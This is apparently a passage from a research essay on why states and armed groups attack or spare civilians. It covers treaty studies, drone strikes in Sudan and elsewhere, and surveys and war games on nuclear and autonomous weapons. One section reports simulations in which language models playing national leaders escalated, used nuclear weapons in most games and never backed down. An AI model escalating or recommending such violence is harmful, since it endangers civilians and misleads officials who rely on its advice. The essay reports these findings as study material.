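Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, looked only at killing. They estimated how many enemy civilians each state killed intentionally in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than other states did, even among democracies or when both sides belonged to the treaty. The findings held when they excluded either the world wars or occupations.

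The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the two studies measure different things. Morrow's category for civilians includes torture and internment as well as killing. France scores badly for 1914 because it put 45,000 German and Austro-Hungarian civilians in camps. But an army that commits frequent major violations gets the same score whether it kills ten thousand people or a million. Morrow also counts bombing as a separate issue, so his scores for the treatment of civilians leave out some of the worst massacres of the century.

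The two studies also measure different outcomes. Morrow estimates the effect of ratification across several issues at once, so a gain for prisoners or the wounded could make treaties look useful even if they did nothing for civilians. Some of the gain comes from rules that individual soldiers can easily break. The four issues of that kind are the treatment of civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, and their combined score averages 4.4 when both sides have ratified and 5.1 when neither has. This score doesn't isolate the effect on civilians. Valentino and colleagues count only civilian deaths, and a treaty could have improved the treatment of prisoners without changing that count.

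Averages may also hide effects that cancel out. If joint ratification makes enemies more likely to match each other's conduct, it can produce more wars in which both sides behave well, but it can also lead both to behave badly sooner once one side breaks the rules. A study of average deaths might then find no effect, even though the treaty had changed the course of many wars.

Another difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. A government that already intends to spare civilians has little to lose by ratifying, so members could have better records even if the treaty restrained nobody. This selection effect may make the treaties look more effective in Morrow's results than they were. It also makes the finding of Valentino and colleagues more discouraging, since members did not kill fewer civilians even with this bias in their favor. The bias could run the other way if states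 that expect a savage war are especially eager to have the law's protection. Neither study can rule out such bias, because nobody can observe how the same government would have fought without the treaty.

The two studies give some reason to think that treaties help enemies coordinate, but little reason to expect ratification alone to prevent mass killing. The evidence will be harder to apply to new wars. Chilton points out that nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer shows which governments intend to comply. A new treaty on autonomous weapons might reveal more about governments' intentions, at least while they could freely choose whether to join. Chilton argues that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would undermine ratification as a sign of intent to comply.

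### When governments attack civilians

The conditions of a war predict attacks on civilians better than treaties do. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main causes. The first is that governments in long wars of attrition become desperate to win and to lose fewer of their own soldiers, and attacking civilians seems to offer both. The second is that a state that wants to annex territory may kill or expel the people who live there because they could rebel, immediately or years later.

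Downes examines the British blockade of Germany in the First World War as a case of desperation. The blockade aimed to starve civilians. Britain needed only the surface fleet it already had, so a treaty banning particular weapons would not have applied to the blockade.

Valentino and colleagues reach similar conclusions with different data. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and wars against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims. They argue that governments kill enemy civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or reduce what the enemy can produce for the war. Britain's bombing of German workers fits both purposes. Religious or ethnic differences between the two sides did not explain which states killed more, and neither did whether a state was a democracy.

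Both studies link civilian killing to attrition and territorial ambition, and their agreement matters because their methods differ. Downes records whether a state adopted a policy of attacking civilians and leaves out states he judges unable to do so. Valentino and colleagues count deaths, include every combatant and control for military strength. Some of their results differ from his, and they cannot say exactly why.

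In his later book *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies are especially likely to attack civilians when they are desperate. The United States and its allies did not aim to kill civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but they won both campaigns quickly against much weaker armies. These campaigns therefore provide little evidence of how they would behave in a long war against an equally strong opponent.

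Morrow's data on when violations begin seem to contradict the argument from desperation. The risk of a first violation is highest on the first day of a war and falls by more than half within a month. Morrow found only nine cases in which a state was the first to start breaking a rule on a large scale after more than a year of war. The state was clearly losing in just one of these cases, when Serbia's retreating army drove about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in 1915 and many of them died.

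Both findings can be correct. Morrow dates the first violation, however minor, while Downes asks whether a government made attacking civilians its policy. If an army loots villages from the first week and starts burning them in the third year, Morrow would record only the looting. Downes's second cause also implies that wars of conquest should produce early attacks. Still, Morrow's dates are evidence against relying on an adversary to keep every rule until it begins to lose.

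Other governments may be able to deter attacks on civilians. Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that states killed fewer civilians when a larger share of their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting civilians. Appel and Prorok infer that these states expected punishment from partners they depended on. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an earlier study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, similarly finds that treaty members comply more when they have strong democratic partners.

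This could explain how a treaty might protect civilians even if a combatant's own membership does not. But nobody observed what the leaders expected. Appel and Prorok also acknowledge that states that care about civilians may prefer allies that do too. The result is most useful for forecasts about governments that depend on others for trade or arms.

All these studies have gaps that probably make states look more restrained than they were. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article in the journal International Organization, objects that research on civilian harm mostly ignores colonial wars, which the article associates with 25 to 30 million deaths, 95 per cent of them civilian. Like the statistical study of gas, these studies leave out governments that kill their own citizens. In both settings, the victims usually had no army that could retaliate and few foreign allies, so two of the main sources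 of restraint in the statistics were missing.

### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The causes identified by Downes and by Valentino and colleagues are mostly motives, and AI does not remove them. A government that wants to take a province and remove its inhabitants will still want to do so if it has AI. One that believes terror will make an enemy surrender can terrorize civilians with shelling, starvation or drones. A state's war aims and battlefield prospects are therefore better predictors of whether it will use military AI against civilians than its technology is.

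Desperation is a partial exception, because some of it comes from the wish to save one's own soldiers. If machines did more of the fighting and fewer soldiers died, a government might feel less pressure to end the war by any means. But it might also be able to fight for longer, and long wars are among those in which states kill the most civilians. The data include no armies that fight mainly with machines, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

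AI could more clearly change the consequences of acting on these motives. Morrow's ranking reflects how many people can break each rule, and targeting software may concentrate the choice to break the rule on civilians among the commanders who set its thresholds. In that respect, the rule would resemble the ban on gas. Frightened or vengeful soldiers might kill fewer civilians, and an enemy could more safely treat a pattern of violations as policy. But violations ordered by a government have been much worse. In Morrow's data, 20 per cent of cases of state-directed violations reached the level of noncompliance, compared with 1 per cent of cases of individuals acting on their own.

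Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, calls military capacity a "double-edged sword". A weak army has less control over its soldiers, who may become desperate, and finds it harder to use force selectively. Greater capacity can reduce the killings that result from these problems, but it also makes killing civilians easier for a government that sees a purpose in it. Applied to AI, the argument implies that the same targeting system could lower civilian deaths under one government and raise them under another.

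The threat of punishment by allies and trading partners may also weaken, because a partner that wants to keep selling arms has a reason to accept the excuse that the AI malfunctioned.

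## Evidence on armed groups

Studies of wars between states leave out rebels, militias and terrorist groups, although such groups take part in most of today's wars. *Behind the scenes* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) reports that aid workers had seen more armed groups emerge in seven years than in the previous seven decades, many with loose command structures and shifting alliances. Some armed groups have massacred whole communities, while others have fought for years and mostly spared civilians.

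### Why retaliation threatens them less

Many guerrilla groups have little territory to attack, and their members can hide among the population, so a state often cannot find and punish them. Retaliation can even help such a group. If soldiers shell villages while looking for a few bombers, some survivors may join the rebels, and the government may lose sympathy abroad.

In the repeated game described earlier, a group that gains from a harsh response prefers mutual violence to mutual restraint, so P is greater than R. Suppose T=5 and R=3, as before, but P=4. If the victim retaliates half the time, the threshold for δ is 2/(2−0.5), or about 1.33. Since δ cannot exceed 1, the group will not hold back however patient it is. More reliable retaliation raises the threshold further, to 2 if the victim always responds.

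Groups that govern territory have more to lose. Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, collected taxes and had offices and oil wells, which an American-led coalition bombed. Other governments can also put pressure on a state that arms a militia, because the state has trade and a reputation to protect. But the state can often deny the connection, so attribution is again a problem.

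### What restrains some groups

*Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2017), by the political scientist Jessica Stanton, uses statistics and case studies to compare governments and rebel groups in civil wars from 1989 to 2010. Many on both sides largely avoided attacking civilians. Stanton argues that they did so deliberately, after judging how people at home and abroad would respond to violence.

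Stanton recounts that an international commission on Darfur, in western Sudan, reported in 2005 finding no evidence of a "systematic" or "widespread" attack on civilians by either of the two main rebel groups, though it noted several incidents in which rebels killed civilians. In the same war, government-backed militias known as the Janjaweed were burning villages and killing the people who lived there. The rebels also had guns and vehicles, so a lack of means cannot explain why they killed fewer civilians.

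Jo's *Compliant Rebels* examines why some rebels follow international standards and others do not. It covers killing civilians, recruiting children and giving outsiders access to prisoners. Its central thesis is that groups seeking legitimacy are more likely to comply. For the killing of civilians, Jo tests this against rival explanations, including a group's military strength and access to lootable resources.

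A group's war aims affect whose approval it needs. Rebels who want their own state need other governments to recognise it. Fazal (2017) contrasts them with groups such as Al Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which want to overturn the international system and so have little reason to respect its laws. Governments are reluctant to make formal agreements with rebels who challenge state sovereignty, which makes it harder to reward good conduct.

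The link between legitimacy and compliance does not prove that the wish for recognition restrains armed groups. Leaders who dislike killing civilians may also be the ones who open political offices and talk to diplomats. They might have behaved in much the same way if nobody abroad had been watching.

An armed group that ignores foreign opinion might still limit its violence against civilians if it depends on them, because they can withhold food, recruits and information. A comparison of rebel groups since the Cold War found that where groups could win support from local civilians, violence tended to fall as the groups grew stronger. Where foreign sponsorship or illegal trade replaced that support, stronger groups killed more civilians. A study of killings from 1989 to 2009 found that recruiting children was associated with more violence against civilians only in groups without civilian support.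 The effect of a new weapon on civilians may therefore depend on how the group that acquires it feeds and pays its fighters.

Leaders also need their fighters to obey. For the ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), six scholars worked with the organisation for two years on eight case studies in five countries, including two state armies and several types of armed group. The ICRC identifies socialization, the process by which fighters come to accept rules and then follow them in battle, as the key. How this happens depends on the group's structure. A commander's order may be enough in a centralised force, but elders or religious leaders may have more influence over a militia that lives among its own community.

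Eight cases can show how restraint develops, but not how common it is. Researchers also find it easier to study groups that will talk to them, and those groups may care more than others about their reputation.

### Two groups that sought mass killing

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Nine months earlier they had killed at least seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto.

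The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* and interviewed key members extensively, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Police raided its premises two days after the Tokyo attack and soon arrested its leaders. The cult's lack of ability, and then the police action, limited the deaths. There is no sign that the leaders held back out of concern for civilians.

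Few groups have followed Aum's example. Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind, the anthrax letters sent to American media and the US Congress in 2001. In the years after the Tokyo attack, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without such an attack. The forecasters may have overestimated what terrorists could do, how many wanted to do it, or both.

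Islamic State killed mostly with ordinary weapons. In June 2014 its fighters shot more than a thousand captured Iraqi recruits near Tikrit. That August they began killing and enslaving the Yazidis, a religious minority, in a campaign that UN investigators later called genocide. The group also used mustard gas, and international investigators held it responsible for a 2015 attack on the Syrian town of Marea. But its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its executions did. Air strikes killed some of its weapons specialists, and by 2019 it had lost its last territory in Iraq and Syria. Islamic State published films of its own massacres, so a moral objection to killing civilians probably doesn't explain why its gas attacks killed so few people.

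Even a group like this may adjust its violence when it needs local support. *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* examines 290 organisations in civil wars between 1970 and 2018, along with Islamic State's choice of targets in different parts of Syria. It argues that militants who fight one another use up resources and come to depend more on civilians, so they devote a smaller share of their violence to high-profile attacks on easy civilian targets. That share could fall without any drop in the number of such attacks if the group attacked more targets of other kinds.

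### Drone attacks in 2025 and 2026

Drones have already spread widely among armed groups. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), from an organisation that records political violence around the world, counts 469 armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in five years. Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents.

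In Colombia, most drone attacks have targeted police, soldiers and rival groups, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war*. The attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and attacks affecting civilians rose sharply. In West Africa, ACLED has counted at least 69 drone strikes since 2023 by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and about 20 by two Islamic State affiliates, according to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*. Most of JNIM's attacks hit soldiers and allied militias, an ACLED analyst said in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. But some hit markets in communities that seemed to side with the government. JNIM may therefore spare the villages it depends on and attack those it considers hostile.

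The cases from Colombia and the countries where JNIM operates may not be typical, because these places account for only a small part of all drone attacks by armed groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of such attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

The worst recent figures come from Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which grew out of the Janjaweed, have been fighting the army since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed that the conflict killed more than 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). In the first half of the year, the office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.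 The true death toll is probably higher. The figures do not separate the RSF's victims from the army's, or deliberate attacks on civilians from other strikes that killed them.

UN investigators have attributed some attacks to the RSF. On 4 December 2025, drones hit a kindergarten in the town of Kalogi during a ceremony, then the people who came to help, and then a vehicle taking the wounded to hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children, according to allAfrica's *Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026). Three successive strikes are hard to explain as a single mistake. The army has carried out similar attacks, including strikes that killed at least 70 people at a hospital.

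Drone attacks in Sudan also became deadlier in 2025, killing nearly four times as many people per attack as in 2024. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED figures showing that attacks rose by 81 per cent while deaths from them, including those of fighters, rose by 600 per cent. Larger warheads, better operators or more crowded targets could each explain the increase in deaths per attack.

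The RSF has not needed drones to kill civilians on a large scale. The UN Human Rights Office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the RSF's final assault on El Fasher in October 2025, according to JURIST's *RSF atrocities committed during capture of Sudan city amount to war crimes*. That is more than three times as many civilians as both sides' drones killed in the first ten months of 2026. ICTJ's *Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF Amount to Genocide* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the RSF had committed genocide there.

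The RSF fits the finding about groups that do not depend on local people. *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the same UN mission found grounds to believe that a network involving people and companies in the United Arab Emirates and several African countries had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. The Emirates deny backing the RSF. The wish for recognition evidently did not restrain the RSF much either, since it went on attacking civilians after setting up a rival government in 2025.

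Outside pressure may have had some effect. Dabanga's *Int'l pressure had temporary positive effect in North Kordofan* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN's deputy human rights chief said international pressure over El Obeid, a city under partial siege by the RSF, had brought a temporary improvement. But the UN attributed to the RSF 29 drone strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations across eleven Sudanese states between 20 October and 4 November.

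This record contains little evidence of AI use. The UN's press release on the 2026 deaths does not mention AI, and up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped the RSF operate and maintain drones and other advanced weapons. Some drones may have used software to navigate or follow a target, but nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose the markets and hospitals. The attacks therefore show what some groups will do with remote-controlled aircraft, but not yet how AI changes a group's conduct.

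### Whether inability has been the main barrier

Scharre was optimistic about armed groups in 2018 mainly because they could not carry out very large attacks. If inability were the only barrier, cheaper AI would matter more for armed groups than for states, many of which can already kill on a huge scale. Aum's failures and the RSF's need for foreign drone operators both support this view. A group too poor to hire hundreds of contractors might be able to afford software that does part of their work.

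Most armed groups could already kill far more civilians than they do. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary people killed hundreds of thousands, many of them with machetes. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd. Nearly every armed group can get blades, rifles and vehicles, so a lack of technology cannot explain why most have never attempted a massacre on either scale.

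Some of these groups spare civilians because they would gain nothing from a massacre, which is not restraint in the strict sense. A militia that lives on food from local farmers would lose its supplies by killing them. This dependence protects the farmers, but the protection could disappear if the militia found another source of income.

Even if nearly all groups hold back, the few that do not can cause a disaster. If each of the 469 groups in ACLED's count had a 1 per cent chance of attempting a mass killing with any new weapon it acquired, about five would try on average. If the groups decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows that most groups could be restrained while civilians were safe from the rest largely because those groups lacked the means to carry out a mass killing.

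How much AI helps groups that want to kill on a large scale depends on what is stopping them. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to the availability of commercial parts, open-source knowledge, informal networks for sharing it and improvised production. None of these requires AI. The UN Human Rights Office (2026) likewise described the drones in Sudan as "relatively cheap". AI could reduce the need for skilled pilots and let a few people control more aircraft at once, but it would not by itself supply explosives or protect a group from informers and police raids.

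AI could also weaken restraint in groups that now show it. One analyst quoted by Class FM thinks drone attacks could reduce jihadists' casualties. A group that loses fewer fighters needs fewer recruits, and may care less about the goodwill of the villages that provide them. If AI let it replace more of its fighters with machines, it would become more like a group that lives on foreign money. But it would still need people to buy, repair and launch the drones, and in most places it would depend on local people for food, shelter and warnings of approaching troops.

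## Survey experiments and war games

The historical cases rarely show whether a threat or a norm held a leader back, but experiments can help separate the two. In a survey experiment, researchers describe an imaginary military operation and randomly vary a detail, such as the weapon, between respondents. A large difference in the answers therefore probably comes from that detail. In a war game, people play the leaders or advisers of rival states and work through a crisis. Researchers have less control over a game, but players have to argue with colleagues and respond to an opponent, as real officials do.

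Decisions in survey experiments and war games don't kill anyone. A survey respondent can approve a strike in seconds and never see the result, and a player can start a nuclear war without being harmed by it.

### How firmly Americans reject nuclear weapons

Early survey experiments suggested that the nuclear taboo was weak. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda target. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) recounts that respondents preferred a nuclear strike when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino found that a majority would support killing two million Iranian civilians with nuclear weapons if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

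Carpenter and Montgomery reran the 2017 test in 2020 with added questions about law and ethics, and found respondents more restrained. They argued that much of the aversion to nuclear weapons comes from the norm against killing civilians. A year later, with a third colleague, they argued that the design of such experiments can prime Americans to endorse war crimes. The disagreement suggests that many people hold both views, and their answer depends on which one the question brings to mind. The same may be true of leaders, whose advisers can open a meeting with the expected losses or the legal objections.

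Allison and colleagues ran a broader test in January 2023. They told 1,046 American adults that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on an enemy weapons factory. For each of ten pairs of possible strikes, people rated both on a five-point scale and then had to choose one. Four details varied at random: the weapon, the chance of destroying the factory (65 or 95 per cent), the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") and whether the factory was Chinese or Russian. The results show how much each change moved the average rating when the other details stayed the same.

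| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
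| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| Chinese target instead of Russian | −0.03 (could be chance) |

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most. Among respondents, 71 per cent called the number of deaths very important to their decisions, and 58 per cent called the type of weapon very influential. But approval fell more when a nuclear weapon replaced a conventional one than when deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount". Whether casualties or weapon type mattered more therefore depends on which changes one compares, and exact numbers of deaths might have had a larger effect than these vague words. Respondents objected to certain weapons even when the death toll and the chance of success were the same.

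That objection could outweigh a better chance of military success. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 per cent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time, although it was seven times as likely to fail. This rejection was much firmer than in the 2013 study. The researchers suggest this may be because their respondents could choose among several kinds of weapon and because the enemy was a nuclear power, whereas al-Qaeda, the enemy in the 2013 study, could not have answered with a nuclear strike.

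Fear of retaliation could therefore explain part of the difference. Allison and colleagues think it was secondary, because respondents expected a significant counterattack almost regardless of the weapon, with about 87 per cent expecting one after a conventional strike and 88 per cent after a chemical one. But the survey did not ask how bad the counterattack would be. Someone who expected conventional missiles in reply to a conventional strike and the loss of a city in reply to a nuclear one would answer "yes" both times. The experiment is therefore less able to separate the norm from deterrence than to separate the type of weapon from the number of deaths.

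People who disliked a weapon paid less attention to how it was used. When the deaths described rose from "some" to "a massive amount", approval fell by 0.72 points for a conventional strike but only 0.30 for a nuclear strike. Respondents may have assumed that any nuclear strike would kill a great many people, regardless of the description.

AI weapons were not among the six options, and Allison and colleagues leave autonomous weapons and drones to later research. Public aversion to AI weapons would depend largely on how people classified them. Most people may see a missile aimed by software as an ordinary missile and feel no special aversion to it. In *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, written for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the same researchers think that people accept cyber attacks partly because they seem bloodless. They expect this acceptance to weaken if AI-enabled attacks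 cut off power or water for long periods.

### What people think of autonomous weapons

Asked without further context, most people oppose weapons that choose their own targets. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* gives results from 2018, when 60 per cent of respondents in China and 52 per cent in the United States were opposed. Israelis were evenly divided, and half of respondents in India were in favour. In the same poll, 59 per cent of Russians were opposed (Amnesty International, 2019). When Ipsos asked again in 28 countries in December 2020, 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). A campaign for a ban commissioned that survey, though the question was fairly neutral.

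The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an experiment to test how firm this opposition was. When he told some Americans that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, support rose. Horowitz concludes in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context. Most people know little about the subject, so the way politicians and campaigners present it shapes what they think.

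Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found widespread opposition, objected in her reply to Horowitz that these scenarios made people think only about short-term military necessity, which amounted to asking them to ignore their consciences while they answered. She argued that the "public conscience" to which the law appeals means what people think is right, not what they think is useful. Her objection matters for the legal argument over a ban. For predicting conduct, Horowitz's method is closer to what a government would do, since a leader who wanted to use such weapons would stress necessity.

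*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment that tested one such argument, that the machine makes fewer mistakes. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations force that had located a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. With no further information, 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled. When they read that it was slightly less likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Together, these increases imply that about six in ten would prefer the autonomous drone.

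A still larger advantage in accuracy added little support, so some people objected to the machine however well it performed. Telling respondents that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference, even though most people in a related survey thought responsibility would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone. Much of the opposition seems to have come from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. In another sample, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one 37 per cent. A government could win over many of these people by publishing better figures, whether or not they were true.

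Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded in much the same way to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though support for using autonomous weapons was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

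Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report the largest recent survey in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. People gave higher ratings to uses that left the decision to a person, including software that picks out possible targets for air strikes.

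People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and people who favoured military force were somewhat more likely to do so. Those who morally objected to machines that kill were more likely to oppose the fully autonomous system, but their views of the other five uses hardly differed from other people's. If a taboo on military AI is forming, it therefore seems to cover only weapons that act alone, and not decision-support systems, which raise the problem of loose targeting rules.

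### When the enemy has them too

Support for building AI weapons rises when people imagine that an adversary has them. In August 2018 Brookings, an American think tank, asked 2,000 US internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, and 30 per cent said yes. When the question added that adversaries were already doing so, 45 per cent said yes. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a similar shift in a Gallup survey, in which 39 per cent supported developing autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) observes that American defence officials present the contest with China in the same terms.

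Horowitz's experiments showed a shift in the same direction. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he told students that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. His description overstates the shift in the Gallup figures, where nearly a third remained opposed. The Brookings researchers also asked the same people both questions in a row, so respondents may have guessed that the added detail was meant to change their answer.

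Despite this shift, most Americans polled favour limits on AI weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave 1,202 Americans arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. But 74 per cent favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. In a February 2026 poll described in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted research without deployment.

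These answers are consistent if people would accept a limit that binds both sides but not one that binds only their own. An experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives this reading some support. It found qualified evidence that public opinion pushes democracies to comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to comply too.

These polls, however, measure support for having AI weapons. None included a question about whether people would approve of using the weapons to kill civilians deliberately, or would change their minds if the enemy did it first.

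### Whether soldiers think differently

Officers have more say than voters over how an army uses its weapons. Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. The survey predates today's AI, and soldiers who have since seen drones dominate a battlefield may have changed their minds.

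Later studies of American officers have mostly examined trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal and precise, people kept some control, and there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. But Lushenko defines trust as expecting a system to perform reliably, and an officer could trust a system in that sense and still use it to commit a crime.

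*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers accept a computer's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Their training may be the reason, though the comparison cannot prove it. The result is mildly encouraging about accidental killings, because a person who questions the software may stop it from killing the wrong people. It has little bearing on an army whose commanders want to kill civilians. A cadet in a classroom also has more time to think than an officer approving dozens of targets a day.

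### War games with human players

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Reid Pauly, 2018) examines 26 declassified war games that American policymakers and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies who had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation by those enemies cannot fully explain this restraint, though the players could still have worried about the Soviet Union.

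The players in Pauly's war games look more restrained than the ordinary Americans in the surveys of 2013 and 2017. The format may be one reason. A player has to persuade colleagues, and someone usually asks what would happen after a strike, whereas a survey ends with the strike. Officials may also have known more than the public about what nuclear weapons do. But players had reputations to protect in front of their peers, so they may have been more cautious than they would have been in a real war after losing an army.

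These games are clearly flawed as a way to predict an adversary's behavior because Americans usually played the other side as well. A team of American officials acting as the Soviet leadership shows how those officials imagined Moscow. If they expected too much or too little restraint from Moscow, playing the game could not correct their mistake.

Other games have tested new technology directly. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The results suggested that losing a drone could make escalation less likely, since nobody had died. In a RAND game published in 2020, players representing the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas had widely available autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. These findings are compatible, because leaders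 may have less reason to retaliate for a lost machine even when fast autonomous systems leave them less time to decide against it.

Both games concern escalation between states, which is only part of the danger to civilians.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models to run simulations with eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with groups drawn from 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

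In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The results would be alarming evidence against both deterrence and the nuclear taboo if the players had been human.

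These results are evidence about the models and do not show what any government would do. A language model has no city or family to lose, and it learned about war from text that includes novels and strategy manuals. Its choices can also change with the wording of its instructions or the next version of the software. The results would matter in a real crisis if leaders relied on such a model for advice, because officials under pressure might accept a recommendation to escalate that they would not have thought of themselves.

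### From public opinion to an adversary's leader

Public opinion can restrain leaders who depend on it, as protests against the Vietnam War apparently restrained Nixon. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which British members of parliament changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. Forecasters can therefore give some weight to surveys of a democracy's citizens, at least for acts those citizens would find out about.

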